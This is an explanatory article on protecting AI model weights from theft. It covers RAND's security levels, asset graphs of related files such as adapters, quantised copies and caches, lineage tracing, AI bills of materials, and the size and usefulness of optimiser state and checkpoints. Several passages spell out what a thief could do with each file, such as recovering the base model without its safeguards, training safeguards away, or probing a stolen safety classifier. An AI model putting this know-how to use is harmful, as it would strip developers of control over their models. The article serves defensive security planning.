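# Model-weight theft and the model family: optimiser state, adapters, quantised copies, caches and backups

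## What model weights are and what it means to steal them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the owner's involvement. The developers of many leading models therefore keep their weights secret, and security researchers study model-weight theft, the copying of weights without permission, as a distinct problem.

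A developer usually has many files to protect. Training produces a series of snapshots. The developer then makes specialised versions and compressed copies, and the machines that run the model create temporary files and backups. The files in this model family differ in size and content, and a thief could do different things with each.

### Weights, precision and file size

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model multiplies them by large tables of numbers, called matrices, and applies a few fixed operations to the result. In the simplest case, an input vector x becomes an output vector y = Wx, where every number in y is a sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its own entry in the matrix W. After the last layer, the model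 produces a score for every token that might come next.

The weights are the entries of these matrices. The word usually also covers biases, which are learned numbers that some models add after multiplying. The weights start random. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

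A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and more bits allow finer distinctions between values. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant decimal digits. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common for large models, carries between two and three. File size follows directly:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

"Parameter" here is another word for weight, and the division by eight converts bits into bytes.

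The running example is an invented model with 100 billion parameters. It has 80 layers and a width of 10,240, so the vector for each token holds 10,240 numbers. Attention, the part of each layer that draws on earlier text, runs several computations in parallel, called heads. This model has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, and their size determines how much it must keep in memory about text it has already read. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take 100 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 200 billion bytes, or 200 GB. At 32 bits they would take 400 GB. Quantisation, which converts weights to fewer bits each, would reduce them to 50 GB at 4 bits.

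That is small compared with the largest models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, already put the size of frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the terabytes. One terabyte holds 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

Weights are useless without the architecture, which specifies the number of layers, the sizes of the matrices and the order of operations. The architecture takes up very little space compared with the weights, and RAND notes that a thief might infer it from their structure. In the running example, a square matrix of 10,240 by 10,240 contains about 105 million weights and takes 210 MB, while the matrix that produces the keys is 10,240 by 1,024. A thief could work out the model's width from these shapes and the number of layers by counting the matrices, but couldn't tell from the shapes whether 1,024 means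 8 heads of 128 numbers or 16 heads of 64. A small configuration file, which developers normally keep beside the weights, gives the number of heads.

### The files each stage leaves behind

In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a very large collection of text. The run can last months, so the developer periodically saves a snapshot of the model, called a checkpoint, to return to after a failure. A checkpoint from which training can resume also contains the optimiser state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet have an assistant's role or safeguards.

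In fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on a smaller set of chosen material, such as example conversations, human ratings of answers, or problems whose solutions a program can check. The developer ends up with more checkpoints, the finished assistant, specialised versions for particular uses, and the fine-tuning data. Some developers leave the base model's weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. They may later add the adapter into the base model's weights to produce a merged model.

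To deploy a model, the developer often makes quantised copies, which need less memory, and distributes them to the servers that answer requests. Those servers may load the model from file caches, which hold temporary copies of the model file nearby. As the model runs, it stores key and value vectors for the text it has already processed in a KV cache, and the service may log prompts and answers. Backups can be made at any stage.

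These files are also stored in different places. RAND considers five environments where a developer has to protect a model: training, research on large trained models, internal use, a public API (an interface that lets outside programs send requests to the model), and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model. The same weights may exist in all five at once.

### Copying, distillation and borrowed access

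People use the phrase "model theft" for three acts that have little in common technically.

The most straightforward way to steal a model's weights is to copy the files. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Such a leak is irreversible because the owner can close an account or change a password but cannot recall a file that strangers have already copied.

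Distillation imitates a model without copying its weight files. The imitator sends the model many questions, collects the answers and uses them to train a different model, which has its own weights and possibly its own architecture. Distillation is also an ordinary research technique. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the claims as groundless and called distillation common practice, according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast.

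Imitation also appears to yield less than copying. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memorandum of April 2026 that made accusations against Chinese firms conceded that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. A copy of the weights has those full capabilities, and its holder can also distil from it without a provider limiting the number of questions. The boundary between imitation and copying is somewhat blurred. RAND includes mimicry of weights in its definition of the risk, and researchers have studied model extraction, the attempt to reconstruct a model from its answers. Most of the experts RAND consulted thought the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain.

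An intruder who uses someone else's access to a model does not get a copy of its weights, and does not necessarily get a new model either. In 2026 a worker at a contractor for Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and let a small group of colleagues use it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which follows reporting by Bloomberg, reports that the group kept to simple tasks such as making websites so that Anthropic would not notice and shut it out. Someone who had stolen the weights would not have had to worry about being shut out.

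### What a thief might want

A thief can have four aims: to run the model, to change it, to learn how its developer made it, or to read the data of its users or trainers. A file that is very useful for one of these aims may be useless for another.

Running the model requires the weights, the architecture and computing power. Three AI chips with 80 GB of memory each could hold the 200 GB example model and leave 40 GB for working data. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a million words, or about 1.3 million tokens, would cost less than $7, while the reported cost of training GPT-4 was $78 million. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, makes this point about openly released weights, whose use is harder to monitor than use through an API, and it applies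 equally to a stolen copy.

A thief can change a stolen model by training it further or editing its weights directly. Safeguards learned in fine-tuning are stored in the weights, so a thief can try to train them away. Filters that the developer runs around the model stay on the developer's servers and don't apply to the stolen copy. The amount of work depends on which file was stolen. A base model has no such safeguards to remove, and a checkpoint with optimiser state lets the thief resume training exactly where it stopped.

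A thief who wants to learn how the developer made the model has a less clearly defined target. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the report on weights, notes that this know-how generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact. It is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and someone can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. Model files hold only part of it. The shapes of the matrices reveal the architecture, as described above, and a series of checkpoints records part of the course of training, but neither shows why the developer made its choices.

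The last aim is to obtain information about people. Language models memorise some passages of their training text, so weights can expose a little of it, but stored conversations, caches and fine-tuning data can expose much more. A thief may get such material without accessing a model. Intruders allegedly took about 4 TB from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems, and Tom's Hardware reports that the data included candidates' profiles and personal information. That is twenty times the size of the weight file in the running example, but the data could not be used to run a model.

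### RAND's report and its security levels

Sella Nevo and five co-authors based RAND's 2024 report on published records of attacks and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and 6 government information security specialists. They focused on weights for two reasons. The first was that a weight file combines the results of computing power, data and algorithmic improvements, which are each hard to obtain, and a thief who takes the file doesn't need to obtain any of them. The second was that weights are easier to protect than architectures or training data. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers. Weights are bulky, and most people who work with them never need to read them in full, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that resist copying.

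The report identifies 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They include routes through suppliers, buildings and staff as well as hacking in the usual sense. The report includes a vector if there was evidence of real use, if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were never made public. It scores each vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it is for each of five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). It rates eight vectors as probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones, so a company that plans only against criminals may overlook them.

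These scores are rounded expert judgements that assume a victim with the defences of an average technology company, so they do not apply to a well-defended laboratory. The experts disagreed much more about states than about ordinary criminals.

Each attacker class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop | Examples of what it requires for weights |
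| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted mass attempts | Access control with a log; encryption where practical |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making moderate-effort or untargeted attempts | Storage on servers only; monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central storage; interfaces that hinder copying; two independent layers of security |
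| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output rate; four layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use; eight layers |

RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, which is a weaker claim than the column heading suggests, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. It offers the levels as a rough guide and explicitly not as a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens.

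One reason to guard weights is that they are large, and a very large transfer is easier to notice or slow down. If hardware capped the storage system's total output at one megabyte a second, the 200 GB in the running example would take 2.3 days to copy out. An adapter or a heavily quantised copy would take proportionally less time. RAND warns that comprehensive security around one copy of the weights fails if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, and it treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. To gather them, a developer first has to know which files it has and how they relate to each other.

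## The model family as a graph of related files

### Files and links

An asset graph is a diagram of a model family. Each point is a file, and each link shows that someone can make or rebuild one file from others. Every point has a size, a location, a set of people who can read the file, and a lifetime, which is how long the file exists before deletion. In the running example, the finished assistant might be a 200 GB file that 30 engineers can read and that the developer keeps for years, while a KV cache on a server might last a few minutes. Two identical copies in different places count as two points, because different people can read them and the developer may delete one long before the other.

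A forward link runs from one file to another that the developer made from it, such as a 4-bit quantised copy of a model. A recovery link runs from a set of files to a file that a thief could fully or almost fully rebuild from them without having stolen it. Each rebuild takes some computing, money or skilled work, but the amount can be small. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) reports rebuilding the base weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model from a small number of fine-tuned versions in under five minutes.

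A thief can also follow forward links by repeating the developer's step, so these links need an estimate of the effort involved too. Many links have more than one input. Merging, for example, requires both a base model and an adapter, so a thief with only one of them can't do it. The links can also change after a theft. If researchers find a new way to rebuild one file from others, files stolen years ago become more useful.

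The asset graph is a way of describing the problem and not an established standard.

### What a stolen set makes reachable

Let S be the set of files that a thief holds and b the most that the thief can spend. The reach of S, written R(S, b), consists of the files in S, every file that the thief could produce from them by following links at a total cost of at most b, and everything the thief could do with those files, such as running the assistant or reading a customer's conversation. The marginal value of another file f is the growth of that set:

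marginal value of f, given S = R(S ∪ {f}, b) − R(S, b)

Here S ∪ {f} means the files in S together with f, and the minus sign removes whatever the thief could already reach. The result is a list of files and uses. It can be empty, but an extra file never reduces what the thief can reach.

A file's marginal value can depend on the thief's budget. A state with enough money and staff could train a comparable model from scratch, so stealing the weights mainly saves it time and money. A criminal with a few rented chips can follow only the links that take little compute, and depends much more on which files were stolen.

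Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model trained an adapter to turn the base model into an assistant, and now stores five files.

| File | Size | Made from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 200 GB | Pre-training |
| Adapter | Under 1 GB | Fine-tuning on top of the base model |
| Merged model (the finished assistant) | 200 GB | Base model and adapter |
| 4-bit quantised copy | 50 GB | Merged model |
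| KV cache of a 10,000-token conversation | 3.3 GB | Merged model and the conversation |

To merge an adapter into a base model, the developer calculates an update D from the adapter for each matrix W that it changes, and stores W′ = W + D in the merged model. Anyone who has two of these three quantities can therefore work out the third, apart from small rounding errors. Someone with the merged model can subtract the adapter's update to recover the base model, or subtract the base model to recover the update. Quantisation cannot be reversed as exactly, because it discards digits.

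| The thief has | The thief adds | What the thief gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Adapter | Nothing usable |
| Base model | Adapter | The assistant |
| Merged model | Adapter | The base model, without the safeguards learned in fine-tuning |
| Base model and merged model | Adapter | Nothing |
| Nothing | KV cache | Nothing easily readable |
| Merged model | KV cache | The text of the conversation |
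| Nothing | Quantised copy | The assistant, at somewhat lower quality |
| Merged model | Quantised copy | Nothing, apart from the effort of making one |

The adapter's value depends on which other files the thief has, so no single number would fit the first four rows. The adapter is worthless alone, valuable with either of the large models, and worthless again to a thief who has both. The adapter and the KV cache together are still worth almost nothing. The quantised copy, by contrast, is valuable alone but redundant to a thief who has the merged model.

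A developer should assess a leak together with any earlier leaks of related files. Suppose the adapter leaks in March and the base model in June. An investigator who scores each incident separately would call the first harmless, but if the same person took both files, that person now has the assistant as well as the base model.

### Comparison with attack graphs

Security analysts have long used a similar diagram, the attack graph, for computer networks. Its points are positions that an intruder can hold, such as a login on a web server or administrator rights on a database, and its links are steps such as exploiting a particular software flaw. Some steps require several positions at once. Analysts calculate every position an intruder could reach from a given start, and they commonly assume that the intruder never loses a position once gained. This assumption is a simplification for networks,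 where an administrator can remove an intruder, but it is more accurate for stolen files, because nobody can take back a copy.

An attack graph shows how a thief could reach a file, while an asset graph shows what the thief could do after copying it. RAND's 38 attack vectors would be links on an attack graph. An analyst can join the two graphs to find which single break-in would let a thief do the most.

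Attack graphs and asset graphs call for different defences, though. An administrator can remove a link from an attack graph by repairing the flaw behind it. The links of an asset graph are mostly calculations, such as subtracting one matrix from another, that thieves carry out on their own machines, where the developer can't block them. The developer can only decide which files exist and who can read which combinations of them. In the five-file example, it could delete the adapter after merging or store it where nobody with access to the merged model can read it.

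### The objection that the weights matter most

In the five-file example, the merged model gives a thief most of what they could want. Someone who has it can run the assistant and gains nothing from also having the quantised copy. One could object that the graph only restates, more elaborately, RAND's 2024 argument that weights matter most.

The objection is right for a developer with one weight file and very few copies, and a list would do just as well. It is weaker for a larger family, because "the weights" are then more than one file. The example includes a full 200 GB copy, a usable 50 GB copy, and a third that a thief could assemble from two files, which the developer may keep in different places under different rules. A developer who knows only that weights matter most could miss the third copy.

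In some families, the largest weight file matters least. For example, a company might train an adapter for an openly released base model. Anyone can download the 200 GB base model, so the company loses nothing if a thief takes its copy, but it needs to protect the adapter, which is under 1 GB. At one megabyte a second, a thief could copy the adapter in less than 17 minutes, while the base model would take days.

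A thief who wants to read conversations or continue training needs more than the finished weights. The graph can't be used to rank files unless someone has estimated the resources needed to recover one from another. Researchers have measured those resources for only some links, and mostly on models far smaller than the running example, so much of a real asset graph would contain estimates or unknown values.

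### Which files belong to the family

A file belongs to the family if the developer made it from another member and it gives a thief some of what that member would. Files outside the family may still have to appear on the graph as inputs, because a thief can't follow some links without them. The edges are debatable in several cases.

A distilled student is a model trained to imitate another, its teacher. No known calculation recovers the teacher's weights from the student's, but *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) counts distillation among the ways of deriving a child model from a parent, along with fine-tuning, quantisation and merging. That seems right for theft too, because the student can do part of what the teacher can. A student belongs on the developer's graph if the developer trained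 it on the outputs of a model in the family, but not if a rival trained it through the public API, because the developer doesn't store the rival's model and can't protect it.

Some services speed up generation with a draft model, a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large one can check them all in a single pass. A draft model that the developer distilled from the large model is a member of the family for the same reason as any other student. A draft model that takes the large model's internal vectors as input is also a member, although it is useless without the large model. An unrelated off-the-shelf model is an outside input, and a thief could find a substitute. The marginal value of any of these draft models to someone who holds the main weights is that the large model runs faster and more cheaply.

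In fine-tuning, developers often use a reward model, which scores answers roughly as human raters would, and train the assistant to score highly. They often make the reward model by copying a language model and replacing its last layer, which scores tokens, with one that gives the whole answer a single score. If the copied model belongs to the family, so does the reward model, and it reveals a lot about the family because nearly all of it is a slightly altered copy of the family's weights. A reward model built from an unrelated network is outside the family, but it is still an input to the fine-tuning that links the base model to the assistant. A thief who has the base model could use it to repeat the part of fine-tuning that relies on it.

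A safety classifier is a separate model that screens prompts or answers. It belongs to the model family if the developer made it by fine-tuning a model from the family. An independently trained classifier does not belong, even if some of its training examples came from the assistant, because it can only sort text. A thief does not need the classifier to run the stolen model, but someone attacking the live service could test prompts against a private copy of it until one passed.

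The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens and gives each a number, and the configuration file are tiny files that the developer doesn't make from the weights. Every link that ends in running the model needs both as outside inputs. Ajibode and colleagues describe how Transformers, a widely used software library, needs the configuration file to build an empty network before it can load any weights. Without the file, loading often fails. Its absence offers little protection, though, because a thief who had worked out most of the architecture from the shapes of the matrices could write a new configuration file and try different numbers of attention heads until the model produced sensible text. A missing tokeniser is a bigger obstacle, since the thief would see token numbers without knowing what text each one stands for, but some developers publish theirs.

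Training code is also an outside input. A thief with a checkpoint needs it, or a good imitation, to continue training as the developer would have. The code came before the weights, so counting it as a member of the family would stretch "made from" too far to be useful. It is still just as worth guarding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, lists research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities as critical assets, along with the most capable models and their inputs and outputs.

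### Tracing descent between models

Drawing the graph requires knowing which file came from which, and people often don't record this. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models there and found that uploaders had left blank more than half of the entries for how a model was derived.

Some of the missing history can be read from the weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) describes a method for rebuilding a family tree from the weight files alone. The method first measures the distance between two models' weights, averaged over the layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between the models, so close relatives had similar weights. Distance cannot show which of two models is the parent,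 so the method also uses kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a set of numbers contains more extreme values. Kurtosis tended to rise during pre-training and fall during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned child usually has a lower value than its parent. An algorithm then chooses the tree that best fits both measurements.

The method was tested on collections of 105 image models, each collection descended from five unrelated base models with identical architectures. A link counted as correct only if it joined the right pair of models in the right direction. Accuracy was 94% for a collection with ordinary fine-tuning, between 96% and 100% for two collections with LoRA adapters merged into the weights, and 83% for a collection that mixed the two kinds of model. Quantising half of the models reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

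A developer that found an unlabelled weight file on an old server could use such a method to place it in the family. A thief could use it to sort unlabelled stolen files, and the paper warns that bad actors could use the technique to reverse-engineer proprietary models. The method has considerable limits. The researchers told the program how many trees to expect and whether each model came from pre-training or fine-tuning, allowed each model only one parent, and did not test it on collections the size of Hugging Face.

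*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) relies instead on what uploaders declare. It arranges 1.86 million Hugging Face models into trees that link each parent to its children. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to the asset graph. In its Model Atlas, each point is a model at a specific moment in its training, and each link is a transformation of weights, such as fine-tuning or quantisation. Points can include details such as accuracy and licence, and links can include the training data and optimisation settings, for example. The first version covers about 63,000 models. Most of the atlas is still missing because fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name a parent.

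The atlas has only forward links that never lead back to the starting point, but an asset graph has to allow loops. In the five-file example, the adapter and the base model can be used to produce the merged model, and the adapter and the merged model can be used to recover the base model. The atlas also leaves out where a file is, who can read it and how long it will exist, which matter little for public models that anyone can download. Horwitz and colleagues list merged models with several parents, distillation, and the intermediate states between two saved versions, which are the checkpoints a developer would have on its own storage, as open problems for charting.

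### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, which it describes as guidance, not a requirement. For each model, these include its name, version, producer, architecture, tokeniser type and lineage. The lineage covers predecessors used for fine-tuning or distillation, as well as known derivatives. The known derivatives are a partial record of the model's forward links.

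The elements also include a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) also refers to a model by the hash of its exported file. Hashes are good for finding exact copies, because identical files have identical hashes. Changing one weight or converting the model to 4 bits produces an unrelated hash, so hashes don't help find related files. A developer looking for every version of its model would need both hashes and the kind of weight comparison used in lineage research.

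Another format is SPDX, an international standard for software bills of materials. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors chose 36 new fields for models and datasets from 103 candidates. The new fields could represent everything that ten interviewed practitioners asked for except configuration and deployment, which the working group had postponed to a later version because they were difficult to capture. This gap matters for theft because deployment is when a developer copies the model to many servers.

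*AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that adoption is still limited and that mainstream training platforms generally don't record how a model came about. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to generate records after the fact for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The fields required by the file format were always present, but much of the AI-specific information, such as limitations and meaningful descriptions, was sparse or missing. These are public models whose uploaders had little reason to keep careful records, so the results are weak evidence about a frontier developer's internal records.

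The G7 group wants a bill of materials to show recipients what is in an AI system so that they can track vulnerabilities, and recipients don't need to know about the developer's other files. The group's list has no element for optimiser state, intermediate checkpoints, caches or backups, and a developer could fill in every element for the running model without recording who can read each copy of the weights.

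## Optimiser state and training checkpoints

Optimiser state, which the G7 group's list leaves out, usually takes up more storage than the weights. The optimiser is the part of the training program that calculates how far to move each weight at each step. The most common choices are Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, and its close variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, so a 100-billion-parameter model has 200 billion of them.

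### The two averages that Adam keeps

Training aims to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For a language model, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%. At each step, the program takes a batch of text and calculates a gradient g for every weight, which is how fast the loss on that batch would change if the weight rose slightly. Adam then updates two averages, m and v, and the weight w:

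m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m̂ ÷ (√v̂ + ε)

Here m is the average of recent gradients and v is the average of their squares. Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam corrects them to m̂ = m ÷ (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v ÷ (1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the number of steps so far. The learning rate η sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step but stores the same two averages.

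Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.001 at every step. Then m and √v are both 0.001, and the weight moves by the full η each time. If the gradient alternates between 0.001 and −0.001, √v stays the same but m is only about a twentieth as large, so the weight hardly moves.

The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly old gradients fade from the averages m and v. Language-model developers often use 0.9 and 0.95. With these values, a gradient has 0.6% of its original influence on v after 100 steps, and almost none on m.

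### How large a training checkpoint is

Most developers train in mixed precision. The model does its calculations with a 16-bit working copy of each weight, while the optimiser updates a 32-bit master copy. The master copy is necessary because updates are often too small to change a 16-bit weight. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.00001 would be lost to rounding.

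Each parameter therefore needs 2 bytes for the working weight, 4 for the master weight and 4 for each of the two averages, or 14 bytes in total. *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on saving checkpoints quickly, gives the same figure. The running example needs 1.4 TB, seven times the 200 GB of its 16-bit weights.

The count agrees well with the figures for BLOOM, an openly released model with 176 billion parameters from the research collaboration BigScience. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* lists 2.3 TB for a full checkpoint and 329 GB for the 16-bit weights alone, again a ratio of seven. The published copy, BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states*, takes up 2.51 TB, or 14.3 bytes per parameter. The two checkpoint sizes match if the 2.3 TB is in binary units, as the 329 GB seems to be.

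Some developers save less. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a checkpoint for a 166.7-billion-parameter model that contains the master weights and both averages. It omits the working copy, which the program rebuilds when it loads the checkpoint. The checkpoint takes up 12 bytes per parameter, or 2.0 TB. At that rate, the running example would need 1.2 TB.

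The choice of optimiser also changes the size. Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps only one running sum of gradients and rescales each matrix of updates so that no single direction dominates. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) explains that Muon handles only the matrices in the model's hidden layers, and AdamW handles the remaining weights. Developers can also store the running statistics in 8 bits, and *MuonQ* (2026) describes methods that use only 4.

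| Optimiser | Bytes per parameter (working weight + master weight + statistics) | Running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, 32-bit averages | 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 | 1.4 TB |
| Muon, 32-bit sum | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 1.0 TB |
| Adam, 8-bit averages | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | 800 GB |
| Muon, 8-bit sum | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | 700 GB |

The Muon rows treat every weight as part of a hidden-layer matrix, and the 8-bit rows ignore a small amount of scaling data.

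At one megabyte a second, the 1.4 TB checkpoint would take about 16 days to copy out, compared with 2.3 days for the 16-bit weights. The extra size does little to protect the weights, because Olmo-core labels every array in a checkpoint with its name and role, which lets a program extract the weights without the averages.

Full checkpoints may also be stored in less obvious places than the finished weights. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training run that saved a 923 GB checkpoint for resuming training and about 225 GB of 16-bit weights for serving the model. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because the checkpoint omits a large table that training never changes. The developers wrote the checkpoint to the training machine's own drive, which took about 70 seconds, and accepted that they would lose it if they had to replace the machine.

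### Resuming training with and without the saved state

Training can resume exactly from a complete checkpoint. *FlashNext-RL* reports that a resumed run reproduced the next step of the live run. A thief may not need the same number of chips as the developer. Olmo-core stores its arrays in a form that doesn't depend on how the developer divided the model among machines, although the paper reports no measured restart on a different arrangement of machines.

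*DataStates-LLM* (2026), another paper on checkpointing, says that optimiser state "cannot be omitted" because a successful restart depends on it. That is true for a developer who wants a run to continue as if it had never been interrupted. A thief is more likely to want to improve or change the model, and for that purpose the saved state is largely replaceable.

The best evidence comes from continual pre-training, in which researchers train an already pre-trained model on new text. Published models rarely include optimiser state, so *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) omits it from its main experiments. To test the effect of discarding it, the researchers took a 405-million-parameter model that had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and continued training it on a second collection, SlimPajama, once with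 the saved state and once without. They raised the learning rate again in both runs. The losses differed slightly at first but were similar after 40 billion tokens, and the researchers attributed the remaining difference to chance. They had expected similar losses because the old averages fade quickly. With β₂ at 0.95, a gradient has less than a billionth of its original influence after 1,000 steps.

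In a larger experiment, the researchers trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and then, without the saved optimiser state, on another 300 billion tokens that were 95% SlimPajama and 5% Pile. The second stage cut the model's average loss on the two collections from 1.99 to 1.89. A model trained from scratch on 600 billion tokens from both collections reached 1.87, but needed twice as much additional training. The missing optimiser state was only one of several differences that could explain the gap. Average benchmark scores were also close, at 47.7 for the continued model and 48.0 for the retrained one. The models differed more on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where the continued model scored 28.8% and the retrained one 37.8%. The researchers suspected that they had used too little training data and pointed to later work that applied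 their method without a drop in MMLU.

These models are much smaller than the running example, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. But the state is replaceable because old gradients fade from the averages, and that doesn't depend on the size of the model. Someone with the weights can set both averages to zero and rebuild them by continuing training.

There is some practical demand for the original state. In *Finetuning BLOOM 175-B*, the Hugging Face user mayank31398 asked for it, saying it would be "really helpful" for fine-tuning, and BigScience then uploaded it. But only a thief with a lot of computing power can use it for continued pre-training. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training the running example on 300 billion more tokens would take 1.8 × 10²³ operations, or about five days on 1,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a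 second. A thief with those resources could easily rebuild the averages, which takes only a short time.

### Checkpoints from before the final decay

Some weights saved earlier in a training run may be more useful to this thief than the optimiser state. Developers raise the learning rate over the first steps of a run (warm-up) and lower it towards zero by the end (decay). The weights keep jumping around while the rate is high, then settle as it drops, and the loss falls. The finished model is therefore better to run but harder to train further. It changes slowly at its final learning rate, and raising the rate again (re-warming) undoes some of the settling.

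*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* measured this damage separately from the effect of new text by continuing to train the 405-million-parameter model on the Pile, the same collection as before. Returning the learning rate to its original maximum raised the loss by as much as 0.1, doubling that maximum raised it by 0.2, and the model was slow to recover. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported the same problem, in models that did not seem to recover at all. Raising the learning rate more gradually doesn't help much. According to *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024), the length of the warm-up has little influence on the final loss.

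A checkpoint from just before the decay avoids the problem because its learning rate is still high. The 2024 continual pre-training study tested schedules built around such checkpoints. The rate rises, falls to a moderate level and stays there for as long as the developer wants to continue training. A short decay then produces a finished model. After 300 billion tokens of training, models on these schedules reached about the same final loss as one on a conventional schedule.

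The researchers then trained on three portions of SlimPajama in turn, each with 100 billion tokens. At each new portion they went back to the checkpoint from before the decay and discarded the optimiser state. The loss jumped sharply but recovered immediately. In this study, then, losing the optimiser state did brief harm, while losing the high learning rate did more lasting harm. A thief who has to choose between the older weights and the optimiser state should prefer the weights. They are also smaller, taking 200 GB at 16 bits in the running example, while the optimiser's two averages take 800 GB.

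The advantage may not be large. In the test with three portions, a model that went through repeated warm-up and decay ended with a fairly similar loss. The main benefit of the new schedules was that the researchers didn't have to fix the length of training in advance. All of these results come from 405-million-parameter models trained on the same kind of text throughout.

*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) reports that when a model's training was extended from 8 trillion to 8.3 trillion tokens, raising the learning rate again by any amount lowered accuracy. The best results came from starting at the low final rate and decaying it further. A finished checkpoint is therefore a good starting point for a small amount of extra training, but the low rate is a handicap for bigger changes. When a separate 2024 study trained its English model further on German text, the run that stayed at the low final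 rate learned the least German. A checkpoint from before the decay is probably most valuable to a thief who wants to change the model substantially, for example by adding a language.

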